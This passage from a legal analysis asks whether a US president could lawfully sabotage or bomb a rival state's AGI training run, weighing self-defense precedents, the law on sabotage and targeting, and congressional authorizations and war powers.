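The same OLC lawyers took the second course. They argued that Webster's wording was too strict for an age of nuclear missiles and terrorism, and they proposed weighing four factors:

- the probability of an attack;
- the likelihood that this probability will rise, so that a chance to prevent the attack may pass;
- whether diplomacy is a practical alternative;
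- the amount of harm an attack could do.

Under this approach, force can be justified against an unlikely attack if the potential harm is great enough. The lawyers concluded that Bush could find force necessary even if Iraq was relatively unlikely to attack, because the harm could be exceptional and the opportunity to prevent it could be brief.

One cited authority is the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment on a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary had stopped work because it feared environmental damage, and it pleaded necessity. The court accepted that a distant peril can be "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable, but rejected Hungary's plea because the damage was uncertain. In the AI case, the date is close but the attack is uncertain, so the judgment weakens the president's case more than it supports it. The judgment also concerned an excuse for breaking a treaty, not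 for using military force.

OLC also cited the Cuban missile crisis. President John Kennedy said in 1962 that any "substantially increased possibility" of the use of nuclear weapons might count as a threat to peace, although there was no evidence that the Soviet Union would soon fire its missiles from Cuba. In an internal memorandum, OLC called the blockade self-defense. But the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, defended it by citing a resolution of the Organization of American States, a regional body, and observed that Kennedy had not invoked Article 51. The crisis is therefore weak evidence that other countries had accepted a wider right of self-defense.

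### Osirak and the doctrine of preemption

The usual distinction is between anticipatory force, which meets an attack that is about to happen, and preventive force, which removes a danger that might lead to an attack later. The closest historical test of preventive force is Israel's bombing of Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981. Israel claimed Iraq intended to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs and that the chance to destroy it would soon pass. Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

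All fifteen members of the UN Security Council condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter in *Resolution 487 (1981)*. Several had quoted the *Caroline* formula and noted that Israel had spent months planning. The Israeli ambassador replied that it made no sense to apply Webster's formula to a state facing nuclear destruction.

The United States voted for the resolution but gave a narrow reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. In 1989 the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, gave a broader reason, that there was no evidence Iraq was planning an attack. Just Security quotes a passage stating the US position that a state's capacity to destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for force. If that is still the US view, an intelligence report that a rival will soon have a decisive weapon is not enough to justify force.

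Israel's strike on Osirak closely resembles Option C. Both involve a single unfinished installation and a claim that it will soon be too late to act. The president's case is weaker than Israel's on intent, because Iraq considered itself at war with Israel, while the rival has no known plan to attack. It may be stronger on timing, because the rival could copy a finished AI system to other sites within hours, whereas Iraq could not have moved a reactor.

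Later practice is less clear. When Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, few governments protested, and the Security Council did nothing. But Israel did not acknowledge the raid for more than a decade, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so neither asked other states to take a position on the law.

The September 11 attacks led the United States to argue openly for using force earlier. President George W. Bush told West Point graduates in June 2002, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long." His National Security Strategy that September proposed adapting the concept of imminence to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning, and acting even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. The administration called this preemption, a word that usually describes a response to an attack already in preparation.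 Many lawyers thought the doctrine also covered prevention.

Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who writes for Just Security, maintains that the US government has never adopted a right of preventive self-defense. His claim fits the official terminology, since OLC called its Iraq theory "anticipatory," but it is harder to reconcile with the theory's content, which would have allowed force against a program that might lead to an attack at an unknown date. But when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its formal justification rested mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions. Government lawyers may have doubted that preemption would persuade other states.

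### The April 2026 memorandum on Iran

The most recent official account of US self-defense law, the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), barely depends on whether an attack is imminent. In the document, dated April 21, legal adviser Reed Rubinstein defended the war on Iran as a new round of an old conflict. Lewis and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters in *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades* that he published it days before the May 1 deadline for getting approval from Congress.

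Rubinstein began with attacks on Americans and Israelis by Iran and the armed groups it supports. He argued that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least 2024, and that the United States lawfully joined it in June 2025 to defend Israel. In his view, the ceasefire that month did not end the conflict because both sides kept preparing to fight. A state in an ongoing conflict does not have to show before each new operation that another attack is imminent. He claimed that it also does not have to reassess necessity and proportionality, though he thought the operation satisfied both.

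Finucane's reply is persuasive on several points. President Donald Trump had announced an "Official END" to the 2025 war. The claim also confuses the rules for conducting hostilities with the rules on when a state may attack. The former apply once an armed conflict exists, and the capture of one soldier can be enough to start one, so the existence of a conflict cannot show that a state was entitled to attack. Finucane notes that nobody would excuse Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine on the ground that the two countries were already fighting. He adds that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel after June 2025.

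Rubinstein relied on a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan. Egan had said that a state already fighting an armed group need not prove imminence again before every action. He did not say that the requirements of necessity and proportionality stop applying. Ashley Deeks, a former State Department and White House lawyer, said at a Brookings session in March, before the memorandum appeared, that lawyers generally understand those two requirements to limit even an ongoing conflict. Chris Fonzone, who led OLC from 2023 to 2025, thought Israel's ongoing conflict was probably the administration's best argument, though not necessarily a winning one.

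Deeks also criticized another US claim, that the United States could strike Iran because Iran would retaliate against Americans after an expected Israeli attack. She considered this nearly circular, because it would let the United States strike first whenever an ally planned to use force. The same objection would apply if a president ordered Option A and then defended Option C as protection against retaliation for the sabotage.

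The ongoing conflict theory does not fit the invented case, in which the two countries are at peace. In a footnote to the memorandum, however, Rubinstein wrote that the "last effective opportunity" to defend civilians from a nuclear attack by a rogue regime would come before the regime obtained the weapon. Although he did not base the legal case for the war on this argument, a later president's lawyers could cite it and apply the same reasoning to an AGI system.

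### The tests applied to Options C and D

The table applies each test to the known facts.

| Test | For the president | Against the president |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | Nothing on the known facts | Training an AI system uses no force against another state |
| Webster's formula | Training ends in 21 days | The end of training is not an attack, and three weeks leaves time to deliberate |
| The four factors of 2002 | The harm could be immense and the chance to prevent it may pass | The rival's intent is unknown and nobody has tried diplomacy |
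| Ongoing conflict | Nothing, unless the two states have already exchanged attacks | The two states are at peace |
| Necessity | Talks might fail or give the rival time to finish | Talks, sanctions and milder sabotage remain untried |
| Proportionality | Option C is confined to one site and its power supply | Option D extends to many sites for ten weeks |

The president's advisers might overlook how hard it would be to show that force was necessary. If the CIA or Cyber Command could stop the training run without killing anyone, the missile strike in Option C would be unnecessary. To justify the missiles, the government would have to explain why Options A and B would fail, and whether the missiles would do more than delay the project. It would also have to show that it had tried to negotiate, for example by offering to pause comparable American training runs if the rival did the same.

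### Is the last chance to stop a threat enough?

The president's lawyers would probably argue mainly that the United States was about to lose its last chance to defend itself. They could start from the purpose of the imminence rule, which is to ensure that a state fights only when nothing else can protect it. The time left before an attack usually indicates whether a state has reached that point, because a distant attack leaves room for other measures. This reasoning fails if the state would lose its means of defense long before the attack begins.

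Older US arguments support this reasoning. In 1962 OLC quoted former secretary of state Elihu Root's view that a country may prevent "a condition of affairs in which it will be too late to protect itself". In 2002 OLC added a comparison with criminal law, noting that many US states allow a victim to use force before the final moment if waiting would make an effective defense impossible.

The self-defense argument may fit AGI better than it fits most weapons. Until the training run ends, the project depends on one building. Afterwards, if the intelligence assessment is right, the rival could run many copies of the system and use them to find weaknesses in US defenses, perhaps without visible warning. The United States has lived with rivals' nuclear missiles because it could always retaliate. If the new system could remove that ability, the United States could not safely rely on deterrence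 once the system existed.

This explains why the president might have to decide soon, but it does not show that the rival will attack. OLC's 2002 version of the argument relied on Saddam Hussein's record of using chemical weapons, and Rubinstein's footnote refers to a "self-avowedly hostile actor". The hypothetical rival has no such record and has declared no hostile aim. It already has nuclear weapons, but possessing them has never given the United States a right to attack it. The US government told the International Court of Justice in the 1990s that even a threat to use nuclear weapons may be lawful or unlawful depending on the circumstances.

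The most serious objection is that every strong state could make the same argument about its rivals. American companies are also trying to build AGI, so China could reuse the argument in the US letter to the Security Council to justify a missile strike on a data center in Texas. A state could also claim that it was losing its last chance to act when a rival built better missile defenses or learned to track its submarines. Each government would know that its rival reasoned this way and would have more reason to strike first. Article 2(4) would hardly restrain anyone if a state could use force because it expected to become weaker than a rival.

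Weighing probability against harm does little to limit the use of force, because an official who can imagine a large enough disaster can justify almost any strike. Suppose officials fear an attack that could kill 100 million people. At a probability of 1 percent, the expected loss is one million lives. At 0.01 percent, it is still 10,000, far more than the 40 civilians Option C would probably kill. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war.

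The self-defense argument also depends on the quality of the intelligence. OLC's 2002 opinion repeated a CIA assessment that Iraq could restart its chemical weapons programs within weeks or months. After the invasion, US inspectors found no stockpiles. In the AI case, the intelligence agencies have only moderate confidence, and they are predicting how a technology that does not yet exist would affect the balance of power.

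Grimal and Pollard propose a more radical change to the law in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*. They would let AI systems authorize force against grave threats that are not yet imminent, if the systems can calculate that force will be a last resort when the danger arrives. But they call the proposal controversial and accept that present law requires an actual or imminent attack. The proposal also assumes far better forecasts than the president has of the danger from a rival's AI breakthrough.

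On these facts, the objection is stronger than the argument for a strike. The last-chance argument is a sensible rule for when a state may respond to an enemy that has decided to attack, but it can't replace evidence of that decision. If US agencies intercepted an order to use the system against American early-warning satellites as soon as it was finished, a president would have a plausible claim for Option C, even though the attack would still be three weeks away.

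### Could a treaty create the right it cites?

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would ban developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). Like the draft treaty in the first section, it cites Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify "Protective Actions", even against states that never joined. Its Article XII adds that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" because ASI would threaten everyone and could arrive quickly.

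The draft includes several restraints. Outside emergencies, a state would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to limit the action to stopping ASI and publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for ending the attack. The draft rules out annexation and regime change, and an executive council would review each action afterwards. These rules partly address the objection about strong rivals, because the same ban would bind the attacker, so the United States could not bomb a foreign training run while continuing a similar one at home.

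They don't establish that Article 51 of the UN Charter already allows such attacks. States would not need a treaty to authorize the attacks if it did. If Article 51 doesn't allow them, citing it in another treaty cannot change its meaning for states outside that treaty. Under Article 103, members' Charter duties prevail over their duties under other treaties.

The treaty could justify force against its own members by their consent, because a state may agree to foreign military action on its territory. Lawyers dispute whether a state can give that consent years in advance and whether it may withdraw it just before an attack. Many regard the ban on aggressive force as a rule that no treaty can override. Consent also would not justify attacking a country that never joined, and an uncooperative rival is the most likely to stay out.

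Over a longer period, the treaty might change the general understanding of self-defense through countries' practice, if nearly all of them joined and accepted a few protective actions as lawful. A binding Security Council resolution would be faster and could cover countries outside the treaty, but a nuclear-armed rival such as China or Russia could veto it.

### Sabotage below the level of force

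A president who cannot claim self-defense may still have lawful ways to slow a rival's AI program. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue that self-defense would not justify corrupting Chinese training data, because China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack. But they think most such sabotage would fall short of a use of force, so it would not need to be justified as self-defense.

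States have long sabotaged one another in peacetime. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbor to cut supplies to the Allies. Corn and Jensen cite this as an example of common practice, but a common practice can still be unlawful, and in 1939 an international claims commission held Germany responsible for the explosion.

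Physical damage is the most widely accepted sign of force. Option A would break equipment, so other states could call it a use of force even if nobody died. Corn and Jensen note that many people describe Stuxnet that way, although no state has done so officially. Option B would ruin a computation but leave the machines intact, which puts it closer to data corruption. The lack of physical damage would not settle the question for some governments. France, for example, has said that a cyber operation without physical effects may still count as force in some circumstances.

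An operation below that level can still breach the rule against intervention. A rival has the right to decide its own national technology program, so the dispute would be about whether the sabotage was coercive. Corn and Jensen think this depends mainly on what the saboteur wants to achieve. Corrupting some data to slow research may not be coercive, but an operation that dictates China's choices or deprives it of a protected power may be.

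Option B looks risky by that standard. It is meant to stop a program that the rival's government has chosen and supported, and its success would take that choice away for a time. A US lawyer could answer that secret sabotage coerces nobody, because the rival would think its run had failed by accident and would not change its policy. That argument holds only under a narrow definition of coercion and only while the operation stays secret. Britain's attorney general argued in 2022 for a broader definition that includes disrupting a state's control over its own affairs.

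Governments also disagree about sovereignty. France and several other European states believe that hacking computers on another state's territory can violate a separate rule of sovereignty, even without coercion. Britain denies that such a rule exists for cyber operations. In a 2020 speech, Paul Ney described the Pentagon's view as similar to Britain's. Option A is harder to defend if it requires agents to enter the building, because states broadly agree that secret physical operations on foreign soil violate sovereignty.

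International law also permits countermeasures. A state that suffers an unlawful act may respond with a proportionate act that would otherwise be illegal, but only to make the wrongdoer stop and without using force. Corn and Jensen conclude that AI research is not unlawful intervention in most cases, so it usually would not justify countermeasures. A president would need to point to a separate unlawful act, such as continuing attacks on American networks. The theft of AI secrets is a doubtful basis, because international law has no general ban on spying. Even with a valid basis, the sabotage would have to be intended to make the rival stop the unlawful act, and a president who mainly wanted to keep the rival from finishing AGI would struggle to show this.

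### When may US forces target a civilian data center?

The law of armed conflict would apply as soon as missiles hit the data center, whether or not the United States had a right to attack. That law protects civilian buildings. A 1977 treaty, which the United States never ratified although it accepts much of it, defines a lawful target as an object whose nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

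A data center is not military by nature, but it can become a military target through use, for example if officers use its computers to plan air strikes. "Purpose" covers intended future use, so plans to give the finished system to the rival's armed forces would be important evidence. State funding alone would prove little. The United States also counts objects that sustain an enemy's ability to make war as military targets, such as oil facilities whose revenue funds the fighting. Many other states and lawyers consider this too broad because it could make most of a modern economy a target.

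Option C faces an extra difficulty because it would start the war. On the first night, the rival would not be carrying out any military action that the data center could contribute to. The president's lawyers would have to argue that the data center's intended contribution to a future conflict is enough. That argument is easier to make for a missile factory than for a training run with many possible uses.

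Even if the building is a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This rule is separate from proportionality in self-defense, which concerns the size of the whole operation. The 40 expected deaths would be harder to justify if the military benefit was speculative. Planners would also have to count the harm from cutting the power supply if it served homes or a hospital, and from disrupting any civilian services that ran on the same computers. They must take feasible precautions, such as choosing an hour when few people are at work. For Option D, they would have to repeat this analysis for every site.

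### Does a breach of the Charter limit the president at home?

Even if Option C violated the UN Charter, executive branch lawyers could tell the president that US law permits it. They would rely on the 1989 opinion that the Maduro lawyers also used, *Authority of the Federal Bureau of Investigation to Override International Law*. In it, Barr (1989) reversed OLC's 1980 advice that FBI agents could not make arrests abroad in breach of international law. He also concluded that the executive has "the power to authorize actions inconsistent with Article 2(4)" (quoted in Just Security's *Revisiting the Office of Legal Counsel’s Override Opinion*).

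Barr reasoned that the president has inherent constitutional authority to depart from customary international law. He described the UN Charter as a treaty that is not self-executing, so courts cannot apply it as US law until Congress implements it by statute. From this he inferred that the Charter does not restrict the president's powers under Article II.

Critics dispute both the opinion's reasoning and its reach. At the Brookings session, Fonzone called the analysis thin for so large a question and noted that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has treated the U.N. Charter as self-executing. Just Security's *Maduro Capture Operation and the President's Duty to Faithfully Execute U.N. Charter* adds that members of Congress have criticized the opinion over the years and that the Justice Department avoided its conclusions in court.

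The inference also has a gap, because a rule that courts cannot enforce may still bind the officials who swear to uphold the law. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) helps Barr's defenders. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a treaty that is not self-executing creates an international obligation but not, by itself, enforceable domestic law. However, the Court was not asked whether a president may order a breach of such a treaty.

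Extending Barr's reasoning from arrests to missile strikes would also be a considerable step. According to Law & Crime, Jack Goldsmith pointed out that Barr had considered only law enforcement by the FBI. The administration could describe the Maduro raid as partly an arrest, and KION reports that OLC tied its view of international law to "rendition", the forcible transfer of a suspect. Option C involves no arrest, so to approve it on Barr's authority, OLC would have to turn his general remark about Article 2(4) into a rule that covers open attacks on other states.

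OLC might well do so, since presidents have already, on a common reading of the Charter, violated it in Kosovo in 1999 and Syria in 2018. Fonzone thought lasting change would probably have to come from Congress. If Congress wrote the limits of Article 2(4) into a statute, a president who ordered Option C without a valid claim of self-defense would violate US law as well as a treaty. The order would fall into the *Youngstown* category where presidential power is weakest.

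## Does any existing statute authorize force against a foreign AI program?

No known statute authorizes force against a foreign AI program. An authorization for use of military force (AUMF) that covered such a program would give a president stronger legal support than any argument from Article II, because it would put Options C and D in the *Youngstown* category where presidential power is greatest. The 1957 and 2001 authorizations are still in force, but Congress wrote both for other enemies. Congress repealed two Iraq authorizations in December 2025.

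### The 2001 authorization and "associated forces"

The AUMF of September 2001 lets the president use "necessary and appropriate force" against any country, group or individual that "he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the September 11 attacks, or that harbored the people responsible. According to Just Security's *Top Experts’ Backgrounder* (2019), lawyers have long taken this to mean al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and all three branches of government have accepted that it also covers their "associated forces".

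The phrase "associated forces" isn't in the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF). Government lawyers took the idea from the law of war, under which a group that joins a conflict on one side becomes an enemy of the other. In 2012 Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said an associated force must be an organized, armed group that has entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda, and must be fighting the United States or its coalition partners. In 2014 the Obama administration applied the AUMF to the Islamic State, even though it had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it. The administration's lawyers reasoned that the Islamic State was the same organization that US troops had fought years earlier as al-Qaeda in Iraq.

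A president's lawyers would still have to get through three steps to reach the rival's data center:

1. The president would have to determine that the rival took part in the September 11 attacks or sheltered those who did. Nothing in the invented case supports this.
2. Failing that, the lawyers would have to call the rival an associated force. But the rival is a state at peace with the United States, and it is not fighting alongside al-Qaeda.
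3. The force would have to serve the statute's purpose, which is to prevent "future acts of international terrorism" by the covered enemy. A state that trains an AI system is not committing terrorism, however much military power it expects to gain.

The president could claim authority to attack members of a covered group, such as al-Qaeda, if they were working at the data center or the rival had agreed to give them a copy of the finished system. Just Security argues that the force would have to be necessary and proportionate to the threat from al-Qaeda itself, so a few terrorists' access to a national AI project would not justify destroying it. It also points out that "harbored" is in the past tense, so a state that shelters al-Qaeda today does not become a target for that reason alone.

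The words "he determines" are the weakest part of these limits because they let the president decide the facts, and a court would be reluctant to review that decision. A president could sign a determination without evidence. But the military's lawyers would have to accept it, and an honest Article II claim would be easier to defend.

### The attempt to apply it to Iran

Officials in Donald Trump's first term considered using the 2001 AUMF against a state that had not carried out the September 11 attacks. In 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo publicly linked Iran to al-Qaeda, and many observers thought he was preparing to argue that the AUMF covered Iran. At a House hearing that June, Representative Ted Deutch asked Brian Hook, the State Department's special representative for Iran, whether the AUMF would allow an attack on Iran. Hook told him to ask the department's lawyers.

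Later that month the State Department wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the administration had not so far read the AUMF as authorizing force against Iran. It made an exception for force needed to defend US or partner troops who were fighting terrorists or helping to stabilize Iraq. The exception could cover a clash with a rival's soldiers near a US base, but not a missile strike on a data center in the rival's territory.

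Anderson notes that Trump did not return to the idea of using the 2001 AUMF against Iran when he went to war in 2026. If officials chose not to rely on it even after spending years describing Iran's links to al-Qaeda, it would be a poor basis for attacking a state with no such links.

### How the Iraq authorizations grew and ended

The 2002 AUMF is a better example of how far a president can stretch an old statute. It allowed force to defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq", by which Congress plainly meant Saddam Hussein's government. After US troops overthrew him in 2003, executive branch lawyers came to read the phrase as covering threats that arose in Iraq, whoever was behind them. The Obama administration cited the AUMF as an "alternative statutory basis" for fighting the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, according to JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq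 military authorizations* (2025).

The Washington Examiner's *NDAA passes House with amendment to repeal Iraq war authorizations* reports that Trump relied on the 2002 AUMF for the January 2020 strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Less than seven months earlier, Just Security had written that there was "no viable argument" that this law authorized force against Iran. Soleimani was in Baghdad when he died, and the administration told Congress that the threats covered by the law did not have to come from Iraq's government. Even on that reading, the law would not have authorized force against a training run with no connection to Iraq.

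Congress then repealed the law. The House voted 261 to 167 for repeal in September 2025, and the Senate approved its own version in October. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) names both the 2002 AUMF and the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War, which had allowed force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Congress repealed the authorizations "relating to Iraq" in section 8370 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2026) quotes the line that ended the 1991 law, and Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) confirms the repeal of both laws.

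Congress has rarely repealed a war authorization. It repealed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, the basis for the Vietnam War, in 1971 and an authorization for the defense of Taiwan in 1974. Roll Call overlooks the 1974 repeal when it calls the latest repeal the first since 1971. Repeal also limits a president less than it may seem to, because it does not forbid anything that Article II allows.

### The Middle East resolution of 1957

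Congress passed the oldest surviving authorization at President Dwight Eisenhower's request, to keep the Soviet Union out of the Middle East. It declares that, if the president decides force is necessary, the United States is "prepared to use armed forces" to help a nation in the region that asks for assistance "against armed aggression from any country controlled by international communism".

A lawyer might still stretch the last phrase to cover China, because a Communist party governs it. But the resolution would apply only if China attacked a Middle Eastern country and that country asked for help. It might therefore let a president defend a data center in the Gulf from a Chinese attack, but not bomb one in China.

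The 1957 resolution was still in force on July 30, 2026, when four senators from both parties introduced a bill to repeal it. *Lee, Kaine, Paul, and Merkley Introduce Bipartisan Repeal of 1957 Authorization* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) describes the resolution as never invoked. The House voted 366 to 46 to repeal it in 2021, after Representative Abigail Spanberger criticized it as open-ended in the Congressional Record (2021), but the repeal did not become law. Repealing the 2001 AUMF has less support. The *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act*, a House bill from December 2025, would repeal it and went to committee.

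The annual defense act, which carried the Iraq repeals, could change either law. Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 act as of November 17, 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Defense treaties and the Taiwan Relations Act

A president might also cite a promise to an ally, which section 8 of the War Powers Resolution is meant to prevent. Under section 8, nobody may infer authority to send troops into hostilities from a treaty unless Congress has implemented the treaty through legislation that specifically authorizes the use of troops. Ordinary statutes, including spending laws, must specifically authorize the use of troops and state that Congress intends this as authorization under the resolution. The 2001 AUMF contains such a statement.

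The treaties leave the decision to use force to each country's procedures. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, each NATO member takes "such action as it deems necessary" after an armed attack on another, and Article 11 requires members to carry out the treaty according to their "constitutional processes". The US treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines have similar language. All of these treaty commitments depend on an armed attack, and the rival in the hypothetical case has not attacked anyone.

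The United States has no defense treaty with Taiwan. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force is a matter of "grave concern". The Act requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist such force but does not authorize the president to use that capacity. If a danger arises, the president must inform Congress promptly, and the president and Congress "shall determine, in accordance with constitutional processes," what to do.

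In 2000 OLC argued that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one expresses its approval, so a later statute could authorize force without the words section 8 requires. That argument is reasonable for legislation in general, but it does not turn the Taiwan Relations Act into an authorization, because the act does not approve force in any words. A president could still cite the act, or a treaty, as evidence of an important national interest under Article II.

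In 2021, Senator Rick Scott and Representative Guy Reschenthaler introduced the Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act, which would have authorized force to protect Taiwan from a Chinese armed attack. Neither house passed it. Under a law of that kind, a president could bomb a Chinese data center during an invasion if that helped defend Taiwan, for instance because Chinese commanders were using the center to direct missiles. The president could not bomb it only out of fear of what its AI system might become.

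### What the government's AI directives cover

Section 1642, which allows Cyber Command to respond to attacks in cyberspace by four named countries, is still the closest thing to advance approval. The Trump administration's 2026 AI directives have different aims. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went to the CIA director and the heads of the main security departments in June. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum directs them to adopt AI faster and to guard advanced American models and data centers from foreign adversaries.

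An August memorandum authorizes private companies to conduct cyber operations abroad, but the targets are foreign criminal groups, according to Edwards's *Presidential Memo Seeks to Expand Private Sector’s Role in Fighting Transnational Cybercrime* (2026). In November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign governments and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

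On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* quotes Trump as saying its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Most of its work is domestic, despite its military-sounding name. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will study AI risks to banks, energy, transport and water, and consider whether AI laboratories should have to report security breaches. The force has 120 days to report to the president.

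Clayton sees the subject partly as a contest between states. In an interview after the first meeting, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors and said, "We need to stay ahead of them", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. But the committees he described deal with incident reporting, infrastructure protection and law enforcement. The president could not use such a body to enlarge his own authority, because it has only the powers that he or Congress can give it. If Clayton wanted the CIA to sabotage a foreign laboratory, the president would still have to sign a finding.

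Press accounts of these measures mention no foreign AI program as a target for sabotage or force. This does not prove that no text names one, because a directive or finding could be classified, and members of Congress introduce thousands of bills that attract no attention.

Congress has used economic tools when it has openly acted against foreign AI. It gave the president power to restrict exports, which the government has used to limit sales of advanced chips to China. The same act that repealed the Iraq authorizations restricts American investment in Chinese AI. An opponent of Option C could argue that Congress considered the problem and chose peaceful means, much as it had rejected the seizure of industries before Truman seized the steel mills. The comparison is loose, because there is no sign that Congress considered and rejected an attack on a data center.

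### What an advance authorization would have to specify

Congress could pass an authorization for use of military force (AUMF) against a foreign AI program before any crisis. It gave similar advance authority in 1955, when it allowed Eisenhower to use force to protect Taiwan from attack. An AUMF for AI would be harder to draft because it would have to describe a threat that nobody has yet seen.

The trigger would be the hardest clause to write. "Armed attack" has a long legal history, but people in the field still disagree about what counts as AGI. Trump issued an order in September 2026 that calls for a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence", but a definition written for official correspondence may be useless for deciding when to bomb. Congress could use a measurable threshold, such as the amount of computing power in a training run. This would be easier to verify, but developers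 keep finding ways to do more with less computation, and the threshold would not show what the rival meant to do with the system. A trigger based on conduct, such as an order to use the system against US satellites, would fit the law of self-defense much better, but it would not cover the invented case.

The target clause would have to name a country or describe a class of facilities. The 2001 AUMF does neither, which is one reason it has stayed in use through wars in so many places. Congress could also limit the permitted means. In September 2013 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a draft authorization for Syria that set a 60-day limit, allowed one 30-day extension, and banned the use of ground troops for combat. The full Senate never voted on it. Similar wording could allow Option C and exclude Option D.

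Congress should treat evidence more carefully than it did in 2002. The Iraq AUMF required President George W. Bush to tell Congress that diplomacy alone would not protect the country, but he made that judgment himself and could report it up to 48 hours after he began using force. The intelligence on Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong. An AI authorization could require the intelligence agencies to certify the facts in writing before the first strike, with high confidence and with any dissent attached. The president could not use that authorization in the hypothetical case, where the agencies have only moderate confidence.

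An authorization without an expiry date can outlast the reason for it by decades, as the 1957 resolution has. That resolution was to end when the president decided that the Middle East was secure, and no president has done so. A fixed term of a year or two would suit a technology that changes quickly. It would also require those who want to keep the power to win a new vote.

### Should Congress pass one before a crisis?

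Supporters of a narrow law passed in advance could argue that Congress would think more clearly then than in the last three weeks of a rival's training run. Such a law would also give a president less reason to rely on broad claims under Article II, and it could make a threat to attack more believable. The more than 20 experts and leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of critical AI assets as the top priority, but that strategy would protect American systems from attack. A law that allowed a president to respond to sabotage would be much easier to justify than one that allowed a first strike.

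The best argument against passing an open-ended authorization is the history of earlier ones. In August 1964, Congress approved the Gulf of Tonkin resolution three days after the government reported a second North Vietnamese attack on American ships, which almost certainly never took place. President Lyndon Johnson then used the resolution to fight a war that few of its supporters had expected. Members voting on an AI authorization would also have the disadvantage of not knowing the rival, the system or the likely response.

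The rival's leaders would also read the law, and they might respond by moving the program underground, spreading it over several countries or hurrying to finish it. They could also pass a matching law that named American data centers. The law would not improve the president's position under the UN Charter, since Congress can authorize a treaty breach only under US law. If the bill failed, opponents of a later strike would cite the vote as evidence that Congress had refused to authorize it.

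Congress could partly address the problem of the rival's reaction by passing the law in secret, as it has done once. In January 1811 it met in closed session and authorized President James Madison to occupy East Florida, then Spanish, if the local authorities agreed or if another foreign power tried to take it. Congress did not publish the act until 1818. A modern Congress of 535 members would struggle to keep such a law secret for a week, and voters could not hold their representatives accountable for a decision they didn't know about.

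More modestly, Congress could adopt rules now that guarantee a vote on whether to authorize force within, say, five days of a president's written request, after every member has been briefed on the classified intelligence. That would fit easily within the 21 days in the hypothetical case, but it would not help if the agencies discovered the training run only two days before it ended.

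## What can Congress and the courts do once force has been used?

Congress and the courts could do little about Option C, because the strike would be over before either could act. They would have more time to stop Option D, the ten-week air campaign. No known statute authorizes the campaign, so it would be subject to the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution. But presidents of both parties have found ways around that limit, and in 2026 President Donald Trump continued a war with Iran after both houses of Congress had voted to end it. A ban on spending is harder to evade, but the president can veto it. US courts have nearly always refused to decide whether a president's use of force abroad was lawful.

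### What the War Powers Resolution requires

Congress passed the *War Powers Resolution* (U.S. Congress, 1973) over President Richard Nixon's veto in November 1973. Section 3 requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending the armed forces into hostilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025), the House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted members to give advice while the decision was still open, and it rejected the idea that informing them was enough. In the invented case, the president has three weeks to consult Congress, but the resolution sets no penalty for failing to do so.

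Section 4 of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress in writing within 48 hours after US forces enter hostilities or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must explain why he sent them, on what legal authority, and how long he expects their involvement to last. He must also report when he sends combat-equipped forces into a foreign country or substantially enlarges a force already there. Only a report of actual or imminent hostilities starts the 60-day limit, so presidents usually avoid specifying which kind of report they are sending.

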